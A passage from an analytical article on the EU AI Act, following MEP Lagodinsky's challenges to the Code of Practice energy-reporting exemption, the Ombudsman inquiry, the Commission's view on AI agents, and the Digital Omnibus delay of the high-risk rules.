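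The evidence on late access is weaker. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source. The five members qualified the same point with "reportedly" when they raised it nine days later.

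The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about consultants whom the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet describes the alleged conflicts in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone, a French consultancy, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI products and received a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Intellera, an Italian consultancy, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. If the facts are right, both firms had a commercial interest in the rules. That would be a reason to question the contract even if neither firm had changed the text, because conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent influence that outsiders can rarely prove.

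Pressure from the US government is well documented. In February Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and in April the Commission confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent it a letter pushing back against the Code. Benifei told Fortune that he thought there was pressure from the United States, and that concessions "would never be enough" for the Trump administration. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, maintained that the EU could not trade away human rights or democracy. As with the companies, the evidence does not show which passages, if any, the drafters changed to satisfy Washington.

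Industry groups thought the Code still demanded too much. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and objected to its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Andrews reports that, after publication, the Computer & Communications Industry Association issued a press release criticising the final text as overly prescriptive and going beyond the Act. Meta refused to sign. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that representatives of other technology companies saw improvements. Companies have reason to ask for more whatever they have already gained, so their continued complaints do not show that lobbying failed.

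Lagodinsky's charges were narrower than those in the wider debate. By signing the two letters, he accused the drafters of misreading the Act and the Commission of allowing late cuts without consulting the Parliament. He came closest to alleging favouritism in the question about who had seen the final draft. The March letter refers to "the current geopolitical situation" but does not mention lobbying or the United States. Benifei spoke about American pressure in his own interview, and the two campaign groups made their argument about workshops and consultants without Lagodinsky.

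## The energy complaint and Parliament's oversight from July 2025

Members of the European Parliament had no vote on the Code of Practice, so once the final text was out they could only press the Commission to explain or reconsider. They can send written questions, which the Commission has six weeks to answer, or three for priority questions. Committees can invite commissioners and officials to hearings. The internal market and civil liberties committees also run the joint working group on the AI Act, of which Lagodinsky is a member.

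In the second half of 2025 Lagodinsky wrote a letter, submitted a written question and finally complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. None of these steps can force the Commission to change course. Parliament has stronger powers, such as rejecting the EU budget or dismissing the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it would not use them over a few lines in a code.

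### The energy clause and the exemption

On 29 July 2025, less than three weeks after the final Code came out, Lagodinsky wrote to Virkkunen, arguing that a last-minute exemption in the Code let companies avoid disclosing energy data and that this violated the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). He wanted the Commission to fix the problem in its upcoming adequacy assessment. He had sent the March and July letters jointly with members of other groups, but he sent this one alone.

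Annex XI requires a model's technical documentation to include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that under the Annex, providers that don't know the figure can base it on the computing resources they used.

The Code includes a form for this documentation, with entries for energy. But the Green Software Foundation points to an exemption for providers that lack "critical information" from a "compute or hardware provider", meaning the company that rents or sells them computing power.

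For training, a provider can usually make a rough estimate without much help from its supplier. It knows how many hours of chip time it paid for, and manufacturers publish power ratings for many chips. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company used 10 million chip-hours, that each chip drew 0.7 kilowatts, and that cooling and other overhead added a fifth:

10,000,000 hours × 0.7 kW × 1.2 = 8,400,000 kWh, or 8.4 GWh

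The true figure could be quite different. If the chips drew only 0.5 kilowatts on average and the overhead was a tenth, the total would be 5.5 GWh. With the original figure for the chips and an overhead of half, it would be 10.5 GWh. The AI Office would still learn roughly how much energy the training took. Annex XI separately requires providers to document the computing resources used for training, so most should already have the main input.

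There is a reasonable case for some exemption. A company might rent chips from a cloud provider that designed them for its own use and doesn't publish their power ratings. It might also have built its model on another firm's model and know nothing about the earlier training. In such cases, reporting an invented number would be worse than reporting none. Energy use after release is even harder to estimate because other companies may run the model on their own machines.

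The Commission had doubts about measuring AI's energy use long before the Code. At a 2024 event, Irina Orssich, its head of sector for AI policy, said that energy use had come up in the negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it", according to Euronews. The Commission was still looking for a method in 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that it consulted developers from April to 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the Commission asked how accessible the necessary data was.

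These difficulties justify an exemption only for a provider that has tried to produce an estimate and can show what is missing. A cloud company's refusal to share its electricity readings is not alone enough reason to leave out the figure, since the Annex provides for that case. Lagodinsky therefore had the better reading of the text, at least for training. The harm from the exemption depends on how many companies use it and how strictly the AI Office checks their reasons.

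Providers do not have to publish this documentation. Without the loophole, regulators would have had better data, but the public still would not have learned how much energy a particular model used.

Some environmental advocates wanted the Act to go well beyond record-keeping and set binding limits on efficiency and emissions. Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act* (2025) describes the dispute over this proposal. Opponents preferred separate laws, such as a planned package on data centres, and worried about the burden on small providers. Lagodinsky's complaint had little to do with this dispute because it concerned a duty the co-legislators had already adopted.

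### The adequacy assessment

On 1 August 2025, three days after his letter, the Commission and the AI Board approved the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and that it could not amend the Code to bring it into line with the Act, as he had suggested.

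The Commission was right that it had no power to rewrite the experts' text, which companies were deciding whether to sign. But under Article 56, the assessment depends on whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and nobody can judge that without looking at the individual obligations. The Commission could have defensibly argued that a small gap in one item did not make the whole Code inadequate, but its reply suggested that examining the gap was not its job.

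It also had options short of rejecting the Code, a step that would have left companies without an approved code when their duties began on 2 August. It could have published guidance that read the exemption narrowly. Article 56 also tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes, so the Office could have asked the drafters to revisit the clause later.

Lagodinsky also proposed that the Commission approve the Code by an implementing act, so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. This could have backfired, because the act would have given the exemption general validity along with the rest of the Code unless someone corrected the exemption first. But the act would also have been a binding decision that opponents could challenge in court. The Commission issued its adequacy assessment as an opinion, and EU courts generally do not review non-binding opinions.

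### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reported on 30 October that Lagodinsky had complained to the Ombudsman. Any EU citizen or resident can do this after first approaching the institution concerned, and members of the Parliament get no special treatment. Lagodinsky argued that the exemption contradicted the binding text and made transparency obligations unenforceable. The second claim goes too far if it refers to all of the Code's transparency obligations, because the exemption affects only the energy data.

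Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). Her notice, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, identifies the complainant only as a member of the European Parliament. The complaint it describes matches the one Bertuzzi attributes to Lagodinsky.

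Anjinho asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act, and wanted a first meeting by 20 March. The question about the implementing act lost its practical importance in the middle of the year, when the Digital Omnibus on AI abolished that option.

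The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 8 October 2026). This was a modest result after almost a year. The Commission does not have to act on this, and the companies can keep using the exemption for now. The Ombudswoman could not have settled whether the exemption breaks the Act, because only the EU's courts can make a binding decision on that.

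The Commission's own study may do more to close the loophole. According to Digital Watch, the study is meant to support a framework for measuring AI's energy use and possibly a label for energy and emissions. An agreed method for filling in missing data would make it much harder for a provider to argue that it could not make an estimate.

### The question about AI agents

Lagodinsky got a usable answer sooner to his written question about AI agents. He had warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover the autonomous actions of agents, according to MLex. Virkkunen replied in autumn 2025 with what she called "preliminary observations", saying that the Commission would monitor developments and might take further action.

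In 2026 the European Commission took a firmer position on the definition. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that the law has no separate category for agents, but concludes that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually also has an interface, which makes the whole product an AI system. The rules for both then apply.

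The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities apply to agents. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people or generate content. An agent's abilities can affect its underlying model's status, because the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it designates a model as a systemic risk.

This reading is probably right, because Article 3 defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and includes decisions that affect physical or virtual environments among their outputs. It's harder to say when an agent falls under the high-risk rules, which depend largely on its intended purpose. For example, a customer might use an agent sold for general office work to sort job applications. Under Article 25, this change of purpose can make the customer responsible as the provider of a high-risk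 system, perhaps without the customer realising it.

The Commission still describes its views on agents as preliminary. Its call for outside technical help includes evaluating agents' safety and security. Lagodinsky got an answer to his question about scope, but companies and customers will need more detailed guidance on who is responsible for what an agent does.

### Standards and national authorities

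In late 2025, Lagodinsky broadened his criticism in an interview with the news site EU Perspectives. He complained that technical standards were taking too long and that some member states still lacked the national authorities needed to enforce the Act. He called for infringement proceedings, in which the Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law.

He had a strong legal case on the authorities, because the Act's deadline for designating them was 2 August 2025. But infringement proceedings are slow, and a government can often end them by complying late. They would also have helped mainly with finished products, such as recruitment software or AI in medical devices, rather than general-purpose models.

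He was less accurate in describing the Code as voluntary until there is a standardisation request. Such a request is only for the European standards bodies to start work, and under Article 53 providers may choose another way to comply even once a standard exists. The implementing act, which Article 56 still allowed in 2025, did not depend on one either.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The slow work on standards soon became the main argument for postponing part of the Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the rules for high-risk systems. Companies were due to follow the first of these rules in August 2026, but the standards explaining how to comply might not be ready by then.

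In March 2026 the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees backed the delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including those in employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

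Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of the two lead negotiators, argued that companies needed to know whether their systems were high-risk. She also wanted to remove overlaps with product laws and not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". McNamara, the other lead negotiator, welcomed a compromise that also included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent.

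Lagodinsky had a smaller part in these negotiations than in those on the original Act. He drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, which the two lead committees were free to ignore. He could comment on the talks and try to influence his colleagues, but he did not negotiate the final text for the Greens. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) lists van Sparrentak and Gregorová as the group's negotiators.

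His main public warning was about systems that companies would sell before the new dates. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes him calling Article 111 "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Under that article, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its provider significantly changes it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply in 2030 regardless. Lagodinsky thought the delay gave companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

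Laura Caroli, who also worked on the negotiations for the original Act, gave the example of hiring software. If a company puts it on the market before 2 December 2027 and never substantially alters it, the software may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Other laws would still apply, including those on data protection and employment discrimination. But the company would avoid the Act's specific duties for high-risk systems, such as managing the software's risks and documenting how it works.

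The loophole comes from Article 111, which was already in the 2024 Act that Lagodinsky helped negotiate. The Omnibus gave companies more time to use it, an extra 16 months for the listed uses and an extra year for AI in regulated products. The effect may be limited for software that changes often, since a major redesign would bring it under the rules, but a company might put off improvements to keep its exemption.

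If the standards were not ready, the supporters had a good reason to postpone the duties, but not to permanently exempt systems sold during the extra months. The co-legislators could have given companies until December 2027 to comply while keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would then have had to meet the high-risk rules by the end of that year. Some companies would have had to adapt products already in use, but with plenty of warning. Instead, the Parliament and the Council entered the talks with positions that combined the later dates with the existing exemption.

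Lagodinsky also opposed moving AI in regulated products out of the Act and into the laws for each sector. He called such proposals "very dangerous" because the existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. Caroli described a doll whose chatbot tells a child to do something harmful. She argued that nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the toy safety rules were updated. Lagodinsky added that a company working in several sectors could face different requirements in each.

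Industry groups objected to complying with two sets of rules for the same product, and McNamara accepted that the overlap could be hard for companies to manage. But he too warned that a shift to sectoral laws could delay standards and amount to deregulation. The committees had proposed lighter duties under the Act for products already covered by sectoral laws, which the Commission would update to fill any gaps. This would spare manufacturers some duplication, but protection for people using the products would depend on how quickly the Commission acted.

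The issue helped stall the talks in late April. After twelve hours of negotiation, Greens/EFA issued a release accusing the conservative European People's Party of siding with the far right to exempt industry from AI rules. It also accused Virkkunen of proposing a two-week pause. The release is a partisan account and quotes van Sparrentak and Gregorová, not Lagodinsky.

The negotiators still reached an agreement in time. The European Parliament announced its approval on 16 June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June, about a month before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The adopted law moved the high-risk rules to the two dates the committees had backed in March.
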